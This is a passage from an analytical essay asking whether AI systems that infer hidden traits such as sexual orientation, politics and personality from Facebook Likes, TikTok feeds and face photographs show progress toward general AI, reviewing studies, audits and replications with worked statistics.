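| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
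| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold as narrow AI, although it predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist can. A system that inferred sexual orientation better than any human judge would also be narrow. In 2023 they classified ChatGPT as general, although it was still weak at most tasks. A general system, in their definition, must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also suggest testing whether a system can tell when to ask for help and whether it can work out what other people think and feel. A machine that inferred hidden traits by modelling people's minds would have the second of these abilities, but predicting what people will watch does not show that a feed has it.

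The grid's designers acknowledge that they don't specify which tasks make up generality, or what share of them a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid by listing the human cognitive abilities that a general AI should match, because existing tests omit some of them and rarely make robust comparisons with people. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel devised their five-level scale because the grid allows only two degrees of generality.

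Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum. If generality does come in degrees, sceptics shouldn't say that nothing lies between narrow and general AI. They would do better to argue that a system doesn't move along that spectrum just by improving at a task it could already do.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI have long complained of the *AI effect*, in which critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, each time a computer did something new, there was "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'".

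Dreyfus's remarks about faces partly support the complaint. In *What Computers Can't Do* he wrote that recognising something as complex as a human face seemed to require insight, tolerance of ambiguity and awareness of cues at the fringe of consciousness, a combination "beyond the reach of digital machines". He thought a computer had to check a face against a list of separate traits, whereas the look of a smile depends on the whole face around it. Machines now recognise faces very well, which by Dreyfus's original standard would mean they have something like human insight. A sceptic today is more likely to say that recognising faces never required such insight.

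Dreyfus had attracted ridicule for such predictions before. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) identified Dreyfus's best argument as the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

Still, people who change their minds about a test may simply have learned something. In the 1970s many researchers believed chess drew on the whole range of rational thought. Newell thought it involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and in people it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, showed that a machine could win without most of them. It was reasonable to conclude that chess was a worse test of intelligence than it had seemed. But it would be unreasonable to draw the same conclusion about every task that machines master without ever saying what would count as evidence of intelligence.

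Chollet attributes the AI effect to confusing the process of intelligence with its product. The intelligence behind a chess program, he argues, is that of the researchers who wrote it. In his view, a machine would demonstrate intelligence by acquiring new skills efficiently across a broad range of tasks, and no single skill is enough.

His own test, ARC, has changed too. After systems beat the first version by using far more computing power, its designers made a harder one and then a third. The definition behind the tests has stayed the same since 2019, though a critic could call the new versions moving the goalposts. That definition has always treated success with few resources differently from success with many. The designers have also said in advance how a machine can pass the latest version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts people and machines in environments they have not seen before and counts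 the actions each needs to solve them. A system beats the test if, on average, it needs no more actions than people do.

### GPT-3 and what makes a first step real

A harder problem for the sceptics is that Mitchell's own list of systems hailed as first steps toward general AI includes GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, alongside Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson. Today's general-purpose models descend from the line of work that produced GPT-3. Mitchell could reply that she was criticising a way of reasoning, and that bad reasoning sometimes reaches a true conclusion. Even so, a reader in 2021 who treated GPT-3 as another Deep Blue would have been badly wrong about what came next.

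*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from 2021, made this objection at the time. The reviewer accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, but argues that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. As a rough guess, the post puts chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%. The ratios are then:

from chess to GPT-3: 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000

from GPT-3 to general intelligence: 100 ÷ 1 = 100

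On this scale, GPT-3 is closer to general intelligence than to a chess program. The percentages are invented, and they assume a single scale of the kind that Mitchell doubts exists. But even without them, GPT-3 is more general than the chess program Deep Blue, because it could write, translate and answer questions without being redesigned for each task.

This suggests testing whether a system is a real first step toward general AI by giving it tasks its developers did not prepare it for. Chollet insists that the tasks be new to the developers as well as to the system, since developers who know the tasks in advance can build in the answers. Success on a few such tasks is therefore stronger evidence of generality than success on many familiar ones.

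Another sign of generality is that success at one task makes the next one easier. Chollet says that neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge gained in building it could generalise beyond similar board games. The forum reviewer has a better case in AlphaGo, which beat leading players at Go. Its makers quickly developed its methods into MuZero, which also learned Atari video games. The methods did transfer, but only from one kind of game to another.

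Neither sign requires the system to be very good at anything yet. A small rocket that rises no higher than a treetop is a better start toward the moon than a monkey at the top of the tallest tree, because engineers can build a bigger rocket. ChatGPT in 2023 was more like the rocket, and Deep Blue more like the monkey.

By these standards, systems that infer hidden traits do poorly. X's ranker cannot do a different kind of work unless engineers rebuild it. Face recognisers do a little better, since their embeddings also help predict attributes that nobody trained them to find. But those attributes are still facts about people's faces, and learning them brings the software no closer to translating a sentence or planning a journey.

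However, testing only the finished system can miss a promising method. Sutskever's 2012 image-recognition network could only label pictures, so it would have failed any test of breadth, but the method behind it later worked for translation.

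## How feeds and Likes reveal hidden attributes

A narrow system may still use a promising method, so it matters which methods trait inference needs. The best-known study of trait inference, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), predicted sexual orientation, politics, intelligence and other attributes from Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users approve of a band, film, brand or slogan. It came out a year after Sutskever's network won its contest, but it used two statistical techniques that were already decades old and no neural network.

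### From Likes to traits

The data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who used myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. Kosinski and colleagues made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering a 1 where the user had clicked that Like and a 0 everywhere else. The table has about 3.3 billion cells, but only some 10 million contain a 1, so two people with similar tastes may not share any Likes.

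To get around this, the researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of summarising a large table with a smaller one. It replaced each user's 55,814 entries with 100 numbers, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the user's Likes, with weights that let the components reproduce the original table as closely as possible.

Suppose there are only five users and four pages, two about jazz and two about cars, and SVD reduces the table to two components:

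| User | Jazz 1 | Jazz 2 | Cars 1 | Cars 2 | Jazz component | Car component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each component is 0.71 times the number of pages of that kind the user likes. Ana and Cal share no Likes, but they get the same components because Ben likes both the page Ana likes and the page Cal likes. SVD uses no information about jazz and would produce the same numbers if the pages had no titles.

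Multiplying a user's components by a page's weights gives an estimate of how well the page suits the user. For Ana, this is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 for the second jazz page and 0 for either car page, so a recommender would show her the jazz page. This technique, *matrix factorisation*, breaks one large table into two smaller ones, with a short list of numbers for each user in one and for each item in the other. The lists are embeddings, so researchers can also use them to predict traits.

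The prediction itself needs some users whose trait the researchers already know. For traits with two values, such as gay or straight, Kosinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each component a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability. For quantities such as age they used linear regression, where the total is itself the prediction. If the trait in the example were an interest in modern art, a logistic regression might arrive at these weights:

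total = −1 + 2 × jazz component − 2 × car component

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Ana's total is −1 + 2 × 0.71 = 0.42, which gives a probability of 60%. Cal also gets 60%, Ben gets 86% and Dee gets 2%.

The real regressions had 100 weights and a constant. For sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation they had only 30 weights, because fewer users had supplied that information. To test the predictions, the researchers split the users into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine groups and used them to predict the traits of the tenth, and repeated this for each group in turn.

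| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65% to 73% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | 60% |

For numerical attributes, the researchers reported the correlation, r, between predicted and actual values, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly. It was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 puts about 63% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The result for openness is better than it looks, because when people take the openness test twice, their scores correlate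 at only 0.50.

Few of the Likes that predicted a trait were obviously related to it. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on weaker but more popular cues, such as liking Britney Spears. Likes for thunderstorms and curly fries were associated with high intelligence, and the researchers could see no obvious reason for the link with curly fries.

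The regression can predict a trait from Likes without an explanation of why the two are related. Kosinski and colleagues chose which traits to predict and took the correct answers from tests, surveys and profiles. The software only found the weights that best fitted those answers. With those weights, anyone with a spreadsheet could calculate a prediction for a new user.

### Better than a friend

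Two years later, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a model of this kind with people who knew the user. They reported that the model's predictions of personality correlated at 0.56 with users' own scores, while Facebook friends' judgments correlated at 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the model would put about 69% of people on the correct side of the average for a typical trait, and a friend would put about 66% there.

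According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release about the study, 86,220 volunteers described themselves in a 100-item questionnaire, and the researchers treated their answers as the truth. The model judged the volunteers by their Likes. A friend or relative could draw on everything they knew about the person, but could express it only through a ten-item questionnaire. The model needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227.

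The model had an advantage over the friends because the researchers had used thousands of other people's answers to find out which Likes go with which scores on this questionnaire, while the friends had no training in predicting those scores. A sister may know that her brother panics before every flight and stays calm in any other crisis, but she can't report that by answering ten items about his general character.

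Self-descriptions are also a doubtful standard, since people can be wrong about themselves. But the model's judgments predicted outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and predicted some outcomes better than the users' own judgments did.

Youyou thought the result could lead to "emotionally-intelligent and socially skilled machines" and that the relationships in the science fiction film *Her* seemed to be within reach. Kosinski, however, attributed the result to the machine's ability to store and analyse vast quantities of information, whereas people give too much weight to one or two examples. If he is right, the model did better because it had better records and averaged them properly, neither of which requires social skill.

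Average correlations across many studies are weaker than 0.56. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues of studies that predicted personality from social media. The average correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Profiles of that quality would put between 37% and 41% of people on the wrong side of the average for any one trait. If the errors on different traits are independent, only about 9% of people would be on the correct side for all five main personality traits, compared with 3% for guessing.

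### What 88% means for 1,000 men

An AUC of 88% for men's sexual orientation means that, given a random pair of one gay man and one straight man, the model can tell which is gay 88% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model is right about 88% of men. In the 2013 sample, 4.3% of the men were gay.

To turn the AUC into a number of mistakes, we have to assume something about the scores. Suppose that the scores of gay men and of straight men form two bell curves of the same width, and that the cutoff makes the model equally likely to be wrong about either group. An AUC of 88% then corresponds to an error rate of 20.3%:

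gay men flagged: 43 × 0.797 = 34

straight men flagged: 957 × 0.203 = 194

share of flagged men who are gay: 34 ÷ (34 + 194) = 15%

The model flags 228 men, about 85% of whom are straight, and misses nine gay men. A stricter cutoff that wrongly flags only 1% of straight men would flag 21 men, about 11 of them gay, but it would miss the other 32 gay men.

The model's predictions are still informative, since a man it flags is about three and a half times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random. Whether that is enough depends on the use. An employer or a police force that acted on the list would be wrong about most of the people on it. A video feed that showed all 228 men a clip by a gay comedian would lose little, because those who weren't interested would swipe past it.

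The figures may also overstate how well the model detects hidden traits. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on users' profiles, so every gay man in the data had already disclosed his orientation on Facebook. Men who are hiding their orientation, or haven't recognised it yet, may like different pages, and the study did not test the model on them.

### How TikTok ranks videos

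TikTok users who say the app knew their secrets are talking about a system with far more data than the Likes study had. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document in which TikTok explained its algorithm to employees. It gave four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The document also contained a scoring formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

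Smith's article didn't define the terms. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the P and E terms are apparently a model's predictions for this user and this video, and each V is probably the value TikTok puts on the action. The feed shows the videos with the highest scores. Gizmodo quotes the document's caveat that the equation is "highly simplified", but the equation has the same form as the one X uses.

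Expected playtime explains how the feed could pick up an interest that a user would rather not show. Suppose TikTok values a like at 10, a comment at 20, a second of viewing at 1 and a play at 1. A dance clip that the user will probably like in public, but watch only briefly, might have these predictions:

0.10 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 + 5 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 7.1

A coming-out story that the same user would almost never like or comment on, but would watch for 20 seconds, scores higher:

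0.01 × 10 + 0 × 20 + 20 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 21

These values are invented, but with any similar ones the user gets more coming-out stories without ever having pressed a button.

The computer scientist Julian McAuley read the document for the New York Times. He called the recommendation engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" in an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He thought TikTok's advantage came from combining machine learning with enormous amounts of data and users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

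Engineers at ByteDance, which created TikTok, have also published a recommender design. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which the engineers say ByteDance uses in a commercial product, BytePlus Recommend. They don't mention TikTok, so the paper is only indirect evidence of how TikTok works. One of their production models has about 1,000 embedding tables, which feed a neural network with several branches, each learning to predict one kind of user behaviour.

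Most of the paper is about storage and speed. Earlier systems saved memory by letting some users or items share an embedding, which made predictions worse, so Monolith gives each one its own embedding and deletes embeddings that are rare or out of date. It also keeps learning while people use it. Liu and colleagues point out that images and language hardly change over centuries, whereas a user's interests can change within a minute, so Monolith sends new embeddings to the live system about every minute. In a test on advertising data, updating every half hour gave an AUC of 79.8%, compared with 79.4% for a model that stopped learning. In a live test on one of the company's advertising models, continuous learning improved AUC by between 14% and 18%.

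In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reviewed what outsiders know about TikTok. He concluded that it uses a standard recommender, the kind every major platform has, and thought it implausible that its engineers had made a breakthrough unknown to everyone else in such an active field. Writing in The Daily Star, Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University also calls the recommender "very common". Narayanan thinks TikTok stands out because of its design. On YouTube, a user who gets a bad recommendation has to go back to searching through a list, but on TikTok they can swipe it away. TikTok can therefore show each user more unlikely videos and find interests that a more cautious feed would miss.

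### What the audits found

TikTok's ranking code is secret, so researchers study the feed from outside, for example by creating automated accounts, or bots, that differ in a single habit and comparing their feeds. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than 100 such accounts. Watch time alone strongly affected the feeds, and bots that spent longer on videos about depression often ended up with many more of them. A bot cannot be depressed, but it got the feed of a depressed person because it watched the same videos. A feed that fits someone's state of mind therefore doesn't prove that the software understands that state.

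Researchers have disagreed about which user actions most influence a TikTok feed. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following an account had the most influence on a bot's feed, ahead of how much of a video it watched and what it liked. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat such experiments in early 2025 and found that watching had the strongest effect, which grew when a bot watched for longer or replayed a video. But they also found signs that TikTok ignored some of the bots' likes and follows, and that measuring the effects differently could produce completely different findings from the same data.

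Bots also behave oddly, which is one reason to ask real users for their records instead. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds on them, and Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, argue that such donated data have the authenticity, diversity and history that bots lack. Vombatkere and colleagues analysed records from 220 people. They counted a video as personalised if it matched something in the user's past, such as a hashtag on a recently liked video. Slightly more than half of the first 1,000 videos matched, but about 20% still matched when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok was using known interests to choose 30% to 50% of the videos and exploring with the rest.

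They also found that users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the least, and concluded that liking was one of the main drivers of personalisation. This is weak evidence, because they counted a video as personalised if, among other criteria, it matched one the user had liked. Someone who likes a lot of videos will get more matches even if TikTok ignores every like.

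Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, used an AI model instead of hashtags to describe the content of 2.65 million videos from donated histories, turning each video into a list of numbers. They then compared the videos before and after some 83,000 likes. The videos just after a like were slightly less similar to the liked video than those just before it, though they should have been more similar if a like changed the feed at once. Either a run of similar videos had put people in the mood to like one, or TikTok responds to a like by trying something new.

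Masood and colleagues also sorted the videos into 100 topics. On any one day, people spent about half their viewing time on five topics, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, the videos in people's feeds also became less popular with the general public, which suggests the feed was finding narrower interests. Yet when the researchers tried to predict whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, they were right only 70% of the time.

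These audits measured how closely a feed follows what users watch, but none tested whether the feed can distinguish gay users from straight ones. Their findings may also no longer apply to TikTok in the United States. American companies took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026, after the researchers had collected their data, and The Straits Times' *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (2026) reports that the US operation has updated its algorithms.

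### Why users feel known

Feeds seem perceptive despite their many mistakes partly because the mistakes are easy to ignore. Narayanan estimates that only about 5% of TikTok views lead to a like, and says people swipe past a poor recommendation so quickly that they don't consciously notice it. In the earlier example, 34 gay men might remember the comedian's clip as the moment the app identified them as gay, while the 194 straight men who also got it would have forgotten it by the next video.

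People may also read more into a good match than is there. *In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) examines videos that tell viewers the algorithm chose to show them the video for a reason. In one, the director Natalie Morales describes making a film after years of rejection, and the caption says that anyone who sees it should follow their dream. Several viewers replied that they would. Such a caption always reaches its intended audience, because it is addressed to whoever reads it. Cotter and colleagues invented the term "algorithmic conspirituality" for the belief that such encounters are meant to be.

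People can keep believing in an algorithm even when it makes mistakes. Cotter and colleagues write that when a feed gets people wrong, they often blame themselves for not having behaved enough like the person they are. Cotter and colleagues also cite research on online dating in which people who trusted a matching algorithm had better first dates, although the algorithm was no better at choosing partners.

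Users' theories about the feed are also often mistaken. Masood and colleagues found no sign that a like changes what users see next, though many people believe it does. Someone who likes a cooking video in the middle of a run of them and then gets another can easily assume that the like caused it.

For these reasons, feeling known by a feed is poor evidence that the feed is accurate, though some people who feel this way are surely right. Vombatkere and colleagues cite interviews by Simpson and Semaan with 16 LGBTQ+ users, whose feeds affirmed their identities in some ways and violated them in others. That is roughly what one would expect from a system that detects a person's main interests but not how they relate to each other.

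### Simple models and real structure

A defender of these systems can reply that simple arithmetic may still uncover something true about people. Psychologists call the traces people leave unintentionally *behavioural residue*, and *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* reviews attempts to infer facts about people from such traces online. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding these data to a range of social and demographic facts also gave better predictions than those facts alone, so the data contained information about income beyond obvious differences such as age.

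The defender could go further and say that finding a simple pattern in a mass of detail is what intelligence does. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and that doesn't make it less valuable. SVD similarly reduces 55,814 Likes to 100 numbers that still contain much of the important information about a person's tastes.

But Newton's law also applies to comets and moons Newton had never heard of, while the weights from a Likes study apply only to the people and pages in the data and to others like them. If a different crowd starts liking the curly fries page, the page's weight will be wrong, and researchers can't detect the error until someone collects new test scores. ByteDance's engineers deal with the same problem by updating their embeddings every minute.

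The weakest result in the 2013 study concerned users whose parents had separated. They were more likely to like statements about relationships, including one in which the speaker promises a partner to want nobody else. A reader can easily see why that might be, and could guess how such a person would behave in an argument or what they might want from a friend. But the researchers noticed this theme themselves, and the regression only had a slightly larger weight on some of its components.

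The patterns these models find in feeds and Likes are real, but finding them doesn't take much intelligence because people's tastes are closely tied to who they are. Old statistical methods are sufficient when there are enough records and some people's traits are already known, so success at this task is weak evidence of how near general AI is. Language models can also infer traits from what people write, which may require much more than weighted sums.

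## What face and object recognition systems pick up

Simple statistics work on Likes because each Like is already a meaningful choice. Recognising a face in a photograph takes more than that, because individual pixels mean nothing on their own. Recognition systems are therefore a better candidate for evidence of general AI, but a machine can match people's scores on a recognition test without seeing as people do.

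### How DeepFace compares two faces

DeepFace, the Facebook system that came close to human accuracy in 2014, decides whether two photographs show the same person (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, *DeepFace*, 2014). The software first finds the face and marks six points on it, at the eyes, nose and mouth. It then shifts, rotates and resizes the picture until those points are in standard positions. This can't correct for a head turned to one side, so the software marks another 67 points, matches them to a three-dimensional model of an average head, and uses the model to redraw the face as if it were facing the camera.

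The redrawn picture goes into a neural network with nine layers and more than 120 million adjustable numbers. The early layers respond to simple edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into larger patterns. Facebook trained the network on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people to identify the person in each one. After training, the engineers dropped the last layer, which chooses among the 4,030 names, and kept the 4,096 numbers that the layer before it produces. Those numbers are the face's embedding, and the network can also produce embeddings for people who weren't in the training photographs.

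To compare two faces, the software scales each embedding to a length of 1, takes their dot product, as X's feed does with users and posts, and reports a match if the result is above a cutoff. This method correctly classified 95.9% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photographs. Training the comparison on other pairs from the same collection raised the score to 97.0%, and combining several networks raised it to 97.35%. People scored 97.53%, or about 11 more correct pairs in 6,000 than the combined networks.

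Some of DeepFace's ability came directly from its engineers, who built in the knowledge that heads are solid objects that turn. When Taigman and colleagues left out the three-dimensional alignment step, accuracy fell to 94.3%, and with no alignment at all it was 87.9%. Chollet thinks we should discount this kind of built-in knowledge when judging how intelligent a system is.

The human score came from an earlier experiment in which ten online workers judged each pair and the researchers averaged their answers. The researchers had blacked out nearly everything except the faces. People scored 99.20% when they saw the whole photographs, so DeepFace had nearly matched people who lacked information they would normally use. When the researchers blacked out only the faces, people still scored 94.27%, presumably by using clues such as hair, clothes and the setting.

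Face matching has improved greatly since then. Google's FaceNet soon reached 99.63% on the same test, although in 2016 people still did far better than the best software on a harder collection of pictures. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported that the best algorithms ranked the right person first about 99.9% of the time when searching good portraits of 12 million people. Most of the errors involved ageing, facial injuries or poor pictures. Only a few algorithms could match side views to frontal portraits.

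ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for a leading system, with the cutoff set to allow a false alarm in only one search in 1,000. Mid-ranked products are now accurate too. According to Biometric Update, an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 in NIST's March 2026 results missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

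Machines are now superhuman at searching portraits, since no person could search 12 million of them. But they have improved by doing the same task with more faces and fewer mistakes.

### What the ImageNet contest compared

The best-known comparison of people and programs at recognising objects comes from the ImageNet contest, which Sutskever's team won in 2012. Each program made five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and was marked correct if one of them was right. The organisers also tested two people and published the results in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015). One person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong on a smaller sample.

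In early 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% on the contest's images, beating a human benchmark that was essentially the score of one well-practised volunteer. The idea then spread that machines saw better than people.

This volunteer and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. More than a third of the volunteer's errors came from categories that are hard to tell apart, such as the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog, which few people could name. Another quarter or so came from forgetting that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet seldom had trouble with dog breeds, but it struggled with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, toys, and drawings, though few people would fail to recognise a drawing of a dog.

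Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), with five people who had trained for the task. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, and people were still ahead on inanimate objects, where knowing breeds and species doesn't help. Machines have since passed people by a wide margin on the contest's own scoring, which rewards knowing a long list of labels but doesn't test understanding of what the objects are for or what is happening in the picture.

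### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Face embeddings contain more than identity, and in 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tested whether they also reveal sexual orientation. They used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, all of white people who had described themselves as gay or straight. VGG-Face, a network other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, turned each photograph into an embedding. A logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum Kosinski had used on Likes, then predicted orientation from the embedding.

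The software reached an AUC of 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph of each person, and 91% and 83% with five. People who judged single photographs from the same collection scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang say the gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than the straight men's, with narrower jaws and longer noses, and the lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than the straight women's. They consider this consistent with the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They accept that grooming differed too, but point out that the outline of the face alone predicted sexual orientation with over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women.

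The best-known criticism is *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (not the Mitchell who wrote about the first-step fallacy). They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did. Given one straight woman and one lesbian, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, one percentage point below the software.

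The comparison slightly favors the questions, because the women answered them directly, whereas the software had to find any such signs in the pixels. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no matching figure for men, on whom the software did best. Still, the result shows that knowing how women present themselves is enough to score about 70% for them.

The critics suggest that camera angle explains the differences in face shape. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they think straight men tend to take selfies that way, while straight women hold the camera higher. Kosinski and Wang answer that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, which should have taught it to ignore whatever changes between them. But a researcher found that VGG-Face's embeddings could still be used to tell whether a person was smiling,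 with 92% accuracy, and which way the head was turned, with no errors in 576 images.

### What survived the replication

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites in many countries and tested several of these explanations. One of his models used a face network's embeddings, as the original study did. Another used only the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and jaw. A third used photographs blurred to a five-by-five grid of squares, too coarse to show an eye or a chin.

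| What the judge had to go on | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, software (2017 study) | 81% | 71% |
| One photograph, people (2017 study) | 61% | 54% |
| Seven yes/no answers (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | not given | 70% |
| One photograph, software (Leuner) | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of landmarks only (Leuner) | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares (Leuner) | 63% | 72% |

The 25 squares, which retain only rough colour and brightness, did as well as the landmarks. They also did better than the people in the 2017 study, though on different photographs. The straight women and the gay men in the sample had brighter faces, which might reflect make-up, skin or lighting. Leuner also mentions other possibilities, such as different phones, or dating sites that compress pictures in different ways. If compression contributes to the signal, some of the software's accuracy comes from how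 the images were processed rather than from anything about the people in them.

Other results count against the critics. Accuracy hardly changed when Leuner balanced the numbers of gay and straight men with facial hair, or when he balanced for glasses. He also found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and head angle, the largest being 0.16. But he had already excluded photographs in which the head was tilted up or down by 10 degrees or more, so his data would have missed selfies taken from the most extreme angles.

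Leuner also ran his models on two portraits that each of the three critics had taken of themselves, one styled to look stereotypically straight and the other stereotypically gay, with changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. All three models gave both pictures of each person the same label. Leuner calculates that this would happen by chance once in 512 times, but he treats the models' results as independent even though they came from the same pictures. With six photographs of three people, in similar clothes and lighting, the test can't show much. A label can also stay the same when the score behind it changes a lot, as long as the score doesn't cross the cutoff.

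Wang and Kosinski's software did better on men, while the software in Leuner's replication did better on women. The outline of the face was one of the most informative parts in the first study and one of the least informative in the second. Leuner suggests that the presence of some straight transgender women in his sample may explain part of this. A stable link between orientation and bone structure should have produced more similar results. In both studies, a classifier found some difference between two sets of photographs, but that difference seems to have depended on which photographs were used.

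Kosinski and Wang say that the danger to gay people's privacy is much the same even if all the cues come from grooming and lifestyle. They are right about privacy, since being identified as gay by the police is just as dangerous whether the software relied on make-up or facial structure. But the cues matter for judging the software's intelligence, because detecting a difference in make-up or brightness takes no understanding of the person.

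### Politics and personality from faces

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used a similar method to predict the politics of 1,085,795 people from a dating site and Facebook in the United States, Canada and Britain. Given one liberal and one conservative, the software identified which was which 72% of the time. When both were of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell by only about 3.5 points. Predictions based on a 100-item personality questionnaire were right 66% of the time.

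These pairs were relatively easy because Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, said they didn't know or given some other answer. The 55% he gives for people comes from a review of other studies, in which the judges saw different photographs. People are probably poor at this task, but nobody had tested human judges and the software on the same million faces.

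Kosinski tried three ways of getting from embeddings to politics. The simplest measured how similar a face was, on average, to the liberals' faces and to the conservatives' faces, and divided the first number by the second:

score = average similarity to liberals ÷ average similarity to conservatives

Someone with averages of 0.52 and 0.50 would have a ratio of 1.04 and be classed as slightly liberal. Logistic regression and a deep neural network gave almost the same accuracy as this ratio. A network whose training had nothing to do with politics had already done the difficult step of turning pixels into an embedding, and predicting political orientation from that embedding needed only averages.

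Kosinski also looked for cues that people could name. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look surprised more often. Head angle alone predicted political orientation with 58% accuracy, and all the nameable cues together, including expression, glasses and facial hair, reached 59%. The full model reached 73% on the Facebook photographs. The difference might come from face shape, or from make-up, lighting and other details that his measurements missed. He called for a study with standardised photographs to find out.

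For a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Yilun Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and the same head position, and removed differences in grooming as far as they could. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with people's political views at 0.22. Human judges looking at the same photographs reached 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, either correlation would mean correctly predicting whether someone is more liberal or more conservative than average about 57% of the time.

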